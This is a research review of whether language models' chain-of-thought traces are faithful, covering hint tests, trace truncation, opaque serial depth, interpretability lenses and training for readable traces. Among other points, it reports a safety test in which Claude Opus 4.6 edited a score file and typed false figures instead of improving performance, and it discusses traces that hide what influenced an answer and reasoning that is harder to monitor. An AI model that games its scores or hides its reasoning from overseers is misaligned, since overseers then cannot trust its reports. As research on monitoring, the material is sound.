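A model trained on winding mazes without traces solved 10.0% of them. Swapped traces therefore helped a great deal, even though they described the wrong maze. When Valmeekam and colleagues mixed correct and swapped traces in a smaller experiment, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the share of swapped traces grew. They suggest that it matters more for training traces to be consistent than correct.

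iGSM gave the opposite result on longer problems. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that this is because harder iGSM problems need more calculations in sequence, while the unfamiliar mazes differ in layout but stay the same size. They also point to experiments by Pfau and colleagues, in which meaningless filler tokens helped a model on a task whose parts it could work on at the same time. Filler did not replace reasoning that had to happen in order. A swapped maze trace may work like filler, giving the network extra tokens over which to search many parts of the maze at once. Comparing swapped traces with filler of the same length would test this.

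Rewarding correct answers did not reliably make the traces valid. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on correct traces for grids with random walls solved 89.1% of such grids, up from 56.2%. But the share of its correct paths that had valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the winding mazes, that share stayed at about 98%.

### Wrong answers after correct traces

A model can also write a correct trace and then give a wrong answer. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), the same group fine-tuned pretrained models to answer questions, using traces that a program could verify. With Llama-3.2-1B, this mismatch occurred in up to 52% of the samples in a set of questions about time. On simple artificial stories, the figure was 5.5%, so how often it happens depends heavily on the task.

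Training on traces from DeepSeek-R1 led to the highest accuracy for every model except Qwen3-8B, while training on the verified traces led to the lowest. So the traces that were easiest to check were not the best for training, although the two kinds also differed in style.

Despite these results, what a model writes can still influence its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) edited the traces of four Qwen3 models before the models answered. On questions that the models had answered correctly, replacing the correct answer in the trace with a wrong name made 40% to 64% of the answers wrong, while deleting a step made only 5% to 16% wrong. The models could still see all the evidence in both experiments, so the traces influenced their answers. But a model can copy a name from its trace without following the argument around it, and the smaller effect of deleting a step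 is consistent with that.

### Should people read traces as thoughts?

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should stop calling these traces "reasoning" or "thinking", partly because a trace that resembles human thought may persuade people to trust a wrong answer. They therefore recommend checking the answer itself.

They suggest that models write phrases such as "aha" because people do, and that these phrases are not evidence of a sudden insight. They think a trace may work as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, even if it means nothing to a reader. They point out that nonsense strings can also change a model's behaviour, as when people use them to get around its safety training.

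The researchers don't claim that traces can never be meaningful, only that people can't rely on them to be. The swapped-trace experiments support this narrower claim by showing that a model can write a meaningless trace and still answer correctly, but the researchers had trained those models to write irrelevant traces. The invalid traces from models trained only on valid ones are better evidence about ordinary training.

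Other researchers think the content of traces matters more. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) examines whether traces help because they contain useful facts and intermediate results or because they give the model more computation before it answers. It presents evidence for the first explanation on problems similar to those in training. The iGSM results partly fit both explanations, because models needed meaningful steps on long problems but not on short ones.

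Researchers also disagree about whether the length of a trace reflects the difficulty of the problem. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a model trained on complex mazes that often wrote extremely long traces for an empty grid, where the path is obvious. They conclude that length is a poor measure of difficulty. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), which responds to a related criticism, found a closer connection between length and difficulty in large reasoning models. Carrying a digit makes arithmetic harder for people and makes models write more. In formats where carrying adds less difficulty for people, it also adds less length to the models' traces. The match improves in larger models, which would be surprising if the traces had nothing to do with the problem. The paper does not claim that this makes the traces faithful.

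*State over Tokens* (2025) accepts that a trace is not a faithful explanation but argues that critics should also say what the trace does. It proposes treating the tokens as the state of a computation, somewhat like the numbers in a computer's memory. A program's next step may depend on those numbers even if a person can't tell from them how the program works.

### What makes a trace useful?

A trace is useful if writing it makes the model more likely to answer correctly. Comparing the model's accuracy with and without the trace tests this, but testing whether the trace is valid requires checking it against the problem.

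A valid trace may not help a model solve the problem. The manatee problem has five operations, and the model trained without traces solved 98% of iGSM problems of that length. The written steps let a person check the answer, but a model of this kind hardly needs them.

On longer problems, the model can't do every step internally, so it has to write down some intermediate results. These help by making the right values available for later steps. A step can supply the right value even if it names the wrong quantity, and a shuffled block may still contain numbers that later steps use. A person checking the derivation also needs to know where each value came from, and a model can often get the answer right without recording that correctly.

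## What do shortcuts imply for the faithfulness of chain of thought?

A trace that shows the textbook method is unfaithful if a shortcut produced the answer. But a model can have a shortcut without using it every time, so finding one doesn't show whether a particular trace is faithful. To find out, researchers have to change something, such as the question, the trace or the model's internal activity, and see whether the answer changes.

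### From a shortcut to an unfaithful trace

Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it did an addition seems to be a clear case of an unfaithful explanation. The model got 95 by combining an estimate with a memorised last digit, then explained that it had carried a 1. The evidence against that explanation goes beyond the existence of a shortcut, because Anthropic traced how the model computed that particular answer, and the model wrote its explanation after it had answered.

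Suppose the model instead writes out the columns before it answers: 6 + 9 is 15, carry the 1, and 3 + 5 + 1 is 9. It still has the shortcut, but it could now get 95 from the digits it has written. To test whether it does, a researcher could change the carried 1 to a 0 and let the model continue. An answer of 85 would be good evidence that the model used the written carry. An answer of 95 would mean that it either got the answer another way or noticed the mistake.

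A shortcut can also work inside a written step. The model may recall that 6 + 9 is 15 and then use the 15 in the next column. The trace then accurately shows the order of the steps but not how the model did each one. Human rationales have the same gap, since most people just know that 6 + 9 is 15.

A trace can also look wrong but be faithful. If Haiku had written that the sum is near 92 and ends in 5, so it must be 95, a teacher might have marked the working down, but it would have been a better account of what the model did. A very short trace can be faithful too, even if it is incomplete. Liu and colleagues trained models to skip steps, and when these models divided by three quantities in one line, they left out intermediate results but didn't add any false ones.

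### Planting a hint

One way to test faithfulness is to influence the answer on purpose and check whether the model mentions the influence. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use this design:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint, such as a sentence stating that a Stanford professor favours option B, where B is an option the model didn't choose.
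3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to B.
4. Count the new trace as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint.

Turpin and colleagues used a test of this kind in 2023 to argue that chains of thought are systematically unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava got a similar result with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. In each setting, at least 80% of the traces didn't mention the hint, rising to nearly all of them when the hint was in the question's metadata or consisted of black squares marking an option. These figures rely on another language model's labels, which matched the researchers' own only 80% of the time.

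Reasoning models mention hints more often, but the rates vary widely between models. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the share of traces that acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young cites earlier tests that found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

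The kind of hint mattered as well. Models acknowledged only 53.9% of the hints that appealed to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with people. It is therefore hard to give any model a single faithfulness score, because the score depends on the mix of hints. The results don't cover the closed models that lead the field in 2026.

A hint test can detect only influences that researchers have planted. In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance whether the wording of a question or a partly memorized answer has affected the model. The test also gives no information about questions where the hint did not change the answer. And a model may mention a hint without relying on it, for instance when it compares an answer it has already reached with the professor's opinion.

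### Is an unmentioned hint proof of unfaithfulness?

Zaman and Srivastava think the hint test counts incomplete traces as unfaithful. A network does many things at once, while a trace is a single sequence of text, so any trace has to leave something out. They therefore applied other tests to the traces that had failed the hint test.

In one test, they replaced the whole trace with three dots. If the answer changed, the trace had contributed to it. The answer changed for more than 20% of traces in many settings, and for 60% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's traces when black squares marked the hint. In another test, they trained a model to forget one step of its trace and checked whether this changed the answer it gave without a trace. Among the cases where this test could apply, at least half of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's traces contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

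They also sampled 128 responses to each question and estimated how often at least one of *k* traces would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B with the professor hint, the estimate was close to 90% at *k* = 16. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase with *k* as a sign that many of the single traces were merely incomplete.

That is a generous reading. If each trace had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it with probability $1 - 0.87^{16}$, or about 89%. A person who reads one trace would still miss the hint 87% of the time. Extra attempts made little difference for the other two kinds of hint, so this kind of incompleteness can't explain every omission.

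Their most useful result is that some of a hint's effect on the answer passed through the trace even when the trace didn't mention the hint. They found this using *causal mediation analysis*, which separated the part of the effect that passes through the trace from the part that bypasses it. For example, a hint for B might lead the model to write arguments for B, which might then lead it to choose B. In that case, the arguments do affect the answer, but a reader can't tell why the model wrote those arguments and not others.

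Zaman and Srivastava claim that we can't conclude a trace is unfaithful just because it doesn't mention the hint. They aren't saying that every chain of thought is faithful.

### Cutting and corrupting the trace

Other experiments change the trace instead of the question. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice tests. They cut each trace after each sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer, to see whether its answer was already fixed before the trace ended. In a separate experiment, they put a mistake into one sentence and had the model continue from there.

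In one question, 30% of an imaginary people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two percentages and correctly answered 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in the trace to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. It followed the altered trace even though the question still said 24%.

The table shows five of the eight tests. The first two score columns give roughly the average share of answers that changed, so a higher score means the model relied more on its trace.

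| Test | Trace cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model relied on its trace most in algebra and hardly at all on easy science questions, which it could answer without one. In logic, the trace often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy, so a model can rely on a trace without benefiting much from it.

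Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models relied less on their traces in most of the tests. This fits the step-skipping results, because a model that can do more internally needs the text less. The scores come from a 2023 model whose traces averaged four sentences, so they may not apply to reasoning models that write thousands of tokens.

A model can rely on its trace without changing its answer when the trace is cut. *LIFT* (2025) uses a finer version of the test, which measures how much the probability of the answer $a$ to a question $q$ falls when step $i$ and everything after it are missing:

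$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_n) - \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

Here $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are the steps of the trace. If the model gives the answer a probability of 90% with the full trace and 60% without the second half, it would probably choose the same answer both times. The score is still log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.4, so the second half had some effect.

Neither version can show that a trace is a false account. If the answer stays the same after a cut, the model had enough information to answer without the removed text, but that text may still describe what the model did internally. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning written after the model has settled on a conclusion can be faithful. Repetition causes another problem, because a researcher could delete the second half of R1's trace for the robe problem without changing the answer, even though the first half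 might have been essential.

The mistake test can also mislead. A model that uses its trace may still correct the mistake, which gives the same result as ignoring the trace. A model whose answer follows the mistake may only have copied a number. And the model might never have written the edited trace itself, so its response may not show how it uses its own traces.

### When the model has to write

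The trace arguably has to matter for some problems, because an ordinary transformer runs a fixed number of layers per token. A calculation that needs more sequential steps than those layers allow has to go through the text.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this argument into a measurement. They break a network's computation into simple operations that each take at most two numbers, such as addition or multiplication. The *depth* is the number of operations on the longest path from input to output. Adding four numbers, for example, takes three additions but has a depth of 2, because the network can add two pairs at the same time and then add the two sums.

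*Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest path that doesn't pass through anything a person can read, such as a written token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work it out for a tiny network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output:

1. The first layer multiplies the input by four weights at once (1), then turns negative results into 0 (1). Its depth is 2.
2. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four values by weights (1), adds the results (2) and turns a negative total into 0 (1). Its depth is 4.
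3. The output unit multiplies four values (1) and adds the results (2). Its depth is 3.

One pass through this network allows 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 operations in sequence. Suppose a task needs 30 operations in sequence and no method can shorten it. Three passes allow only 27, so the network needs at least four. If it writes one readable number at the end of each pass, it has to write at least three intermediate results before the answer. If it instead passed unreadable internal values from one pass to the next, it could write nothing until the end, and its opaque depth would be 4 × 9 = 36.

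The numbers are much larger for real models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a depth of at most 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B, the smallest of four Google models, and 11,662 for the largest. Much of this depth comes from adding up long lists of numbers inside each layer, so the figures don't mean that a model can do thousands of steps of reasoning without writing. The figures are also upper bounds, because finding the shallowest version of a network is usually impractical.

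Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rough formula for a standard transformer with $L$ layers, a width of $d$ numbers per token, and a text of $S$ tokens:

$$\text{depth} \approx L \cdot \left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right)$$

With 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, this gives 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the width raises the result only to 5,400, while doubling the number of layers raises it to 10,320. Developers have mostly made models larger without making them much deeper, and Sheffield and colleagues find that depth has grown slowly in open models.

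A different design could change this quickly. Some experimental models feed their internal state back into the network without turning it into words, so their opaque depth grows with every pass. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear.

The necessity argument has limits even for ordinary transformers. It applies only to problems that need a long sequence of steps, and a model can answer many everyday questions in a single pass. It also shows only that some information has to go through the text, which could still be hard to follow or describe the calculation badly. Sheffield and colleagues count tokens as readable if the model first learned them from text or other material people can understand, even if later training makes its traces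 garbled. Their measure therefore describes what a design allows, and a low depth doesn't guarantee a clear trace.

### Steps that leave the page

Step skipping moves work from the text into the network. Suppose the tiny network can do 9 operations per pass but at first does only 3. It needs ten passes for the 30-operation task and writes nine intermediate results. If it learns in training to use its full depth, it needs four passes and writes three. The reader loses six of the nine results, but the opaque depth is 9 both before and after training.

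Sheffield and colleagues also argue that training a model to fold several reasoning steps into one forward pass doesn't increase its opaque depth, because the layers were already there. Opaque depth therefore limits how much work a model can leave out of its trace, but doesn't measure how much it already leaves out.

The shorter trace can be just as faithful. If the network used the three remaining numbers, they are an accurate but less detailed record. A trace can become unfaithful when a model skips a step internally but still writes out a standard version of it, because the written step may play no part in producing the answer.

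### Text that outlives its use

Reinforcement learning can produce that situation without any pressure to mislead. A model may need a written step early in training and later learn to do the same work internally. It may keep writing the step if nothing rewards dropping it. This leftover text is called *vestigial reasoning*, after body parts that have lost their original function.

The advantage formula used to train R1-Zero shows why the text can survive. Suppose that early in training, 8 of 16 responses include a certain step, and 6 of those 8 are correct, compared with 2 of the 8 without it. Half of all the responses are correct, so each correct one has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The advantages add up to +4 for the responses with the step and −4 for the others, so training makes the step more common.

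Later, the model can do the step internally, and 7 of 8 responses are correct in both groups. Each correct response has an advantage of about +0.38 and each wrong one about −2.65. These sum to zero in each group, so training no longer favours writing out the step, but doesn't discourage it either.

Some text in a chain of thought may never have helped the model reach its answer. Training applies the same advantage to a whole response, so a phrase that happens to appear in several correct answers gets the same boost as the calculation that made them correct. These coincidental boosts should mostly cancel out over many examples, but some can remain because training uses a limited number of samples.

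R1-Zero's training had no reward for shorter responses. Such a reward would discourage leftover text, but it could also lead the model to omit steps that a reader needs or to do more of its work internally.

A step that looks vestigial on one problem may be useful on another. Rechecking, for example, is useful when the first attempt is wrong. To show that a kind of step is vestigial, researchers would have to remove it across many problems, including hard ones, and find that accuracy stays the same. Even then, the step might describe work that the model still does internally, so it would be an unreliable record of the model's reasoning but not always a false one.

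### Looking inside the model

Tests on the text can show that an answer came from somewhere other than the written reasoning, but not where. Interpretability research, which studies a network's internal activity, can sometimes find the source. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for concepts that a model is ready to put into words but hasn't written.

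Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, estimates how a small change in a model's internal activity would affect the words it produces, now or later. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activity at layer $\ell$ while the model processes token $t$. The method averages the effect on the final layer over many positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

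Applying $J_\ell$ to a layer's activity gives a ranked list of words that the activity tends to make the model say. Averaging over many prompts picks out activity that generally leads to a word, rather than activity that does so in only one context.

For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 49 without writing any working. The lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 becoming prominent in successively later layers. The model apparently went through the usual steps internally, so an answer given without working can still come from ordinary reasoning.

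Gurnee and colleagues also changed these internal concepts. For a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens shows "spider", although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with one unstated step, such replacements produced the expected new answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

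The inference from a shortcut requires this kind of evidence. Unlike a probe, a replacement that changes the answer in the predicted way shows that the model used the information. The researchers also checked that they weren't simply inserting the new answer along with the new animal, and found that replacing the unspoken step took effect earlier in the network than replacing the answer did.

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the most active of these concepts in Sonnet 4.5 and gave it GSM8K problems. Its accuracy fell much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. They infer that the model writes down what it would otherwise have to hold internally. The trace therefore seems to be part of the calculation in this setting.

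The lens can also show signs of an unsound shortcut. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held the score. As it typed the false figures, the lens showed words including "manipulation". One example can't establish how reliable such a signal is, but checking only the final score would have missed the problem.

The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the activity it picks out accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the network. Some processing bypasses that activity. Researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal concept "Spanish" with "French". When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

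Gurnee and colleagues call this kind of processing automatic, by analogy with things people do without deliberate thought. Their replacements also worked poorly for number words, perhaps because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or represents them in a form the lens doesn't match. A well-practised arithmetic shortcut like Haiku's could therefore be missing from both the lens's output and the written trace.

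## Does training on human explanations make a model's reasoning easier to read and trust?

Training on human explanations can make a model's traces easier to read, although reinforcement learning may later undo this. In older experiments, such training didn't reliably stop models from relying on misleading cues. Its effect on faithfulness is unclear because the most direct evidence comes from training on model-written explanations.

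### Keeping a trace in one language

R1-Zero, which learned to reason by trial and error, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same trace. Its base model had learned mostly from text in those two languages, and a correct answer earned the same reward whichever language led to it. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a *language-consistency reward*:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the trace}}$$

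According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek added this number to the rest of the reward. Ignoring other rewards, a correct maths answer earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 if 90% of its trace is in the target language, and 2 if the whole trace is. A wrong answer earns at most 1. A wrong answer therefore never earns more than a correct one, but among correct answers the model learns to favour those whose traces stay in the target language.

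DeepSeek tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter model that had started from the same kind of cleaned-up traces as R1. With the reward, the model's traces stayed in one language throughout reinforcement learning. Its maths scores were about the same as without the reward, but its coding scores were slightly lower. DeepSeek plotted this drop without giving an exact figure, and the drop could be different for a model nearly a hundred times larger.

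Without the reward, language mixing in the traces increased steadily during training. DeepSeek had filtered out or translated mixed-language traces when it prepared the starting examples, so readable examples were not enough to keep the model's traces readable.

The reward also counts words rather than switches between languages, so a trace with many single English terms can score better than one with a single long English passage. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, gave several models 500 competition problems in Chinese. R1 mixed languages in more of its answers than R1-Zero did (27.1% compared with 10.9%), but it wrote a smaller share of its tokens in the other language (0.38% compared with 0.82%). Only the first result seems to contradict DeepSeek's account. Li and colleagues always took the model's most likely token, which may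 also have affected the counts.

### Forcing a bilingual model into one language

Li and colleagues tested more directly how restricting a model to one language affects its accuracy, using QwQ-32B-Preview. This model mixed languages in 77.4% of its answers to the Chinese problems, but in 0.6% of its answers to the same problems in English. When the researchers blocked all English words, but not mathematical notation, in its Chinese answers, its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, or 28 problems out of 500.

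Some of the language switches have an obvious use. For example, the model wrote the English word "undefined" in a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero. The word is a single token, while either of the usual Chinese terms takes two, and one can also mean "meaningless". The model also switched languages completely when it got stuck, but it usually still failed to solve the problem.

On fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese college entrance exam, though, the model did better when it had to use Chinese. Li and colleagues suggest that it had seen most such problems in Chinese but still tended to switch to English. They then trained a small classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether a switch would help, and used it to block or force switches. This raised accuracy by 1.6 points on the competition problems and 2.9 on the exam problems, though the gains varied a lot between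 test runs.

The loss of 5.6 points may overstate how much performance a model loses when it is trained to use one language. Blocking words makes the model write sentences it has not been trained to write, whereas DeepSeek used a reward during training, so its model had time to adapt. The experiment also covers only maths, one model and one pair of languages.

The language a model is made to reason in seems to matter more than whether it mixes languages. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, tested prompts in 15 languages and found that forcing models to reason in Latin or Chinese script notably improved accuracy. Models tend to reason best in the languages that dominate their training data, so English readers lose little accuracy by asking for a trace in English. Readers of other languages may lose more. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026)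 cites earlier work in which telling models to reason in the user's language made traces easier to check but lowered accuracy, especially for languages with little training data. On questions about local culture, reasoning in the user's language helped.

Language mixing can also be deliberate. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) describes training on traces that keep names, quotations and key terms in Korean and put the rest in English. In most cases, this worked better than reasoning entirely in either language. A Korean reader who knows some English might still find such a trace easy enough to follow.

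### Traces that decay during reinforcement learning

A trace can be in perfect English and still be useless to a reader. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested for this with a score they call *sufficiency of reasoning*. They removed the answer from a trace and asked another model to work it out from the rest, once with the original question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if both attempts give the same answer and 0 if they don't.

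After Qwen2.5-3B was trained by reinforcement learning on 40 kinds of puzzle, the sufficiency of its reasoning traces fell on 17 of them. On a task of flipping and cropping a grid of numbers, the model became more accurate while its traces shrank to a vague plan. A reader could learn which operations the question asked for but not what the grid looked like after each one.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a more complete collapse. The models read descriptions of two research ideas and predicted which had scored higher on a given benchmark. A prediction counted as correct only if the model chose the right idea in both orders, so guessing would score about 25%.

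When Qwen3-8B was trained by reinforcement learning alone, it stopped writing any reasoning partway through training. It could still receive the reward for using the right format. After a penalty was added for responses under 600 characters, the model began to repeat three or four sentences before each prediction.

They then tried fine-tuning the model on explanations first. In one version, a language model searched each research paper for a passage explaining why one method had beaten another and extracted it as a paragraph, which produced examples for 170 pairs of ideas. People supplied these reasons, but a model selected and perhaps reworded them. In a separate version, GPT-5 wrote the explanations, which gave 2,738 examples.

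The table compares results on the main test and two harder sets. One covers benchmarks outside language processing, and the other comes from a different research team. DAPO and Dr. GRPO are variants of the reinforcement learning method used for R1-Zero.

| Training | Main test | Other fields | Other team's test | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels only | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% | None |
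| DAPO only | 72.7% | 46.0% | 65.9% | Missing or repetitive |
| Explanations from papers, then DAPO | 71.4% | 48.4% | 61.8% | Coherent |
| Explanations from papers, then Dr. GRPO | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% | Superficial |
| GPT-5's explanations, then DAPO | 68.9% | 41.1% | 56.5% | Coherent |

Under DAPO, traces stayed coherent whether the model had been fine-tuned on explanations written by people or by GPT-5, so human authorship was not essential. Fine-tuning on the papers' explanations also didn't guarantee good traces. Under Dr. GRPO, the reasoning of the model fine-tuned on them shrank to claims like one idea being better because it was "more recent", although the descriptions had no dates. That model still had the highest score on both of the harder sets.

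The traces may be coherent without explaining the predictions. Researchers usually explain why a method won after they know that it did, and the model learned to write explanations like these before making a prediction. Mule and colleagues judged the traces by reading them, which can show that they are coherent but not that the model used them to make its predictions.

### Do human rationales teach a model to use the right evidence?

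A model can write sensible reasons and still base its answer on a misleading cue. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Ross, Peters and Marasović, 2022) tested whether training on human-written rationales reduces reliance on such cues. The study is now mainly of historical interest because its six models, versions of BART, T5 and GPT-2, had only 140 to 774 million parameters.

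The researchers used human rationales from e-SNLI, where the task is to judge how two sentences relate, and from ECQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday matters. For each task, they trained one version of a model on answers alone and another on answers and rationales. They tested both on examples where familiar cues pointed to the wrong answer. In e-SNLI, such an example might contain "nobody", a cue for contradiction, without being a contradiction.

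The results on the sentence task depended on the model and the amount of training data. With 1,000 training examples, rationales raised the accuracy of the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 on these hard examples by 3.6 points, from 47.6%. With 10,000, they lowered the accuracy of the smallest BART model by 4.5 points, from 71.1%. There were 333 hard examples, so these changes equal about 12 and 15 answers, averaged over five training runs. Overall, rationales tended to help when training data was scarce and hurt when it was plentiful. Larger models benefited more than smaller ones of the same type.

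These models gave the answer first and the rationale second, because earlier work had found this order more accurate. The rationale could therefore affect what the model learned in training, but it couldn't help produce the answer the way a chain of thought can.

The forecasting study by Mule and colleagues includes a more recent check of this kind. Most of their trained models, including those that had learned from explanations, favoured newer ideas on the easiest comparisons. The exception was the model trained by DAPO alone, which wrote the worst traces. This is weak evidence against explanations, since there were only 91 easy pairs and newer methods often are better. But there was no sign that learning to write reasons made the models rely less on how new an idea was.

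### Learning to reason like a person, or to write like one

Fine-tuning rewards a model for predicting the words of an explanation, whatever computation it uses to predict them. This is the main reason to think that imitation teaches a style of writing. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had learned from people's explanations to describe addition as carrying a 1, but it added numbers in another way.

DeepSeek's training of R1 shows how easily the style alone can change. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I", following the first-person style of its rewritten starting examples. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should. It says the reasoning seems lifelike mainly because of choices DeepSeek's engineers made, and warns against taking it as a sign of human-like intelligence.

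The counterargument is that a model can use the steps it writes before its answer. Cobbe and colleagues trained one GPT-3 model on human solutions and another on answers alone, and the first got about four times as many maths problems right. If a model can't solve a problem without writing out the intermediate results, learning to write them may be the same thing as learning to solve it.

Yu and colleagues provide more direct evidence with a second score, the *causal importance of reasoning*. They cut the trace after each token $k$ and record the probability $p_k$ that the model gives to its final answer. They then compare it with $p_T$, the probability after all $T$ tokens:

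$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model gives its answer a probability of 90% throughout the trace, the score is 0. If the probability is 10% for the first half of the trace and 90% for the second, the score is about 0.18 (using natural logarithms).

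Reinforcement learning alone lowered this score on 19 of the 40 puzzles. On puzzles where causal importance and sufficiency both ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning was about 5 points more accurate on average. The traces on those puzzles were hard to check and apparently did not improve accuracy.

The researchers then chose eight puzzles with scores near zero and fine-tuned the model on a few example traces before reinforcement learning. These are the approximate scores at the end of training:

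| Example traces | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

The examples left out the final answers, so the model learned a way of working rather than the solutions. It then relied on what it had learned, which suggests it had picked up more than a style.

However, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the examples after being told to explain each solution as if to a student. They resemble a good teacher's explanation, but people often skip steps, and a rationale with gaps might have much less effect. Repeating the experiment with human solutions to the same puzzles would test this. Causal importance is also only part of faithfulness, because a trace can affect the answer and still leave out a hint or something else that influenced the answer.

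Imitating human explanations seems more likely to change how a model reasons when the model needs the written steps to reach the answer. If it can already get the answer another way, it may learn only how to describe the expected method.

### Should a grader read the trace?

Another way to get better traces is to reward them directly. Without using any example traces, Yu and colleagues added either of their two scores to the reward for a correct answer. Both scores improved, and accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary reinforcement learning. A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its trace, but the improvement remained when they removed copied or paraphrased parts of the question from the traces.

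OpenAI is more cautious. It said in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. The worry is that grading the chain of thought, like penalizing a model for admitting to a shortcut, will change what the model writes without changing what it does.

DeepSeek's reward model for helpfulness scored only R1's final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but its reward model for safety scored the whole response, including the trace. The language-consistency reward also applied to the trace, though it measured only which language the words were in. A reward like that gives a model less incentive to hide its reasons than a grader that judges the reasons themselves.

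Even if graders never see the trace, fine-tuning on polished explanations still trains a model to write text that looks right to people. But if nothing in training favours readable traces, they may become harder to read, as they did in the forecasting study. Developers may have to accept somewhat less readable traces to keep them informative about misbehaviour.

### How much accuracy does readability cost?

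The measured costs are mostly small, and some changes that made traces more readable also raised accuracy.

| Change | Model size (parameters) | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding a single language | 7 billion | Maths about the same, coding slightly lower |
| Blocking English on competition maths in Chinese | 32 billion | 5.6 points lower |
| Blocking English on Chinese exam problems | 32 billion | Higher |
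| Fine-tuning on papers' explanations before DAPO | 8 billion | 1.4 points lower on the main test, 2.4 higher and 4.1 lower on the others |
| Fine-tuning on o3-mini's traces before reinforcement learning | 3 billion | From about 30% to between 50% and 63% with more traces |

Readability explains at most part of the gain in the last result, because the smaller model also learned strategies it lacked from o3-mini's traces. The 1.4-point loss in the forecasting study is about 12 of 869 pairs, too few to show a real loss when the other two tests found effects in opposite directions.

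The forecasting study also shows that the accuracy lost by training on coherent traces depends on which model is used for comparison. The model with coherent traces was 5.7 points less accurate on the main test than the one trained only on correct labels. Someone who only wants the best prediction on familiar benchmarks would therefore do better without a trace, while anyone who wants to check the reasons would have to accept that loss and would still need evidence that the model had used them.
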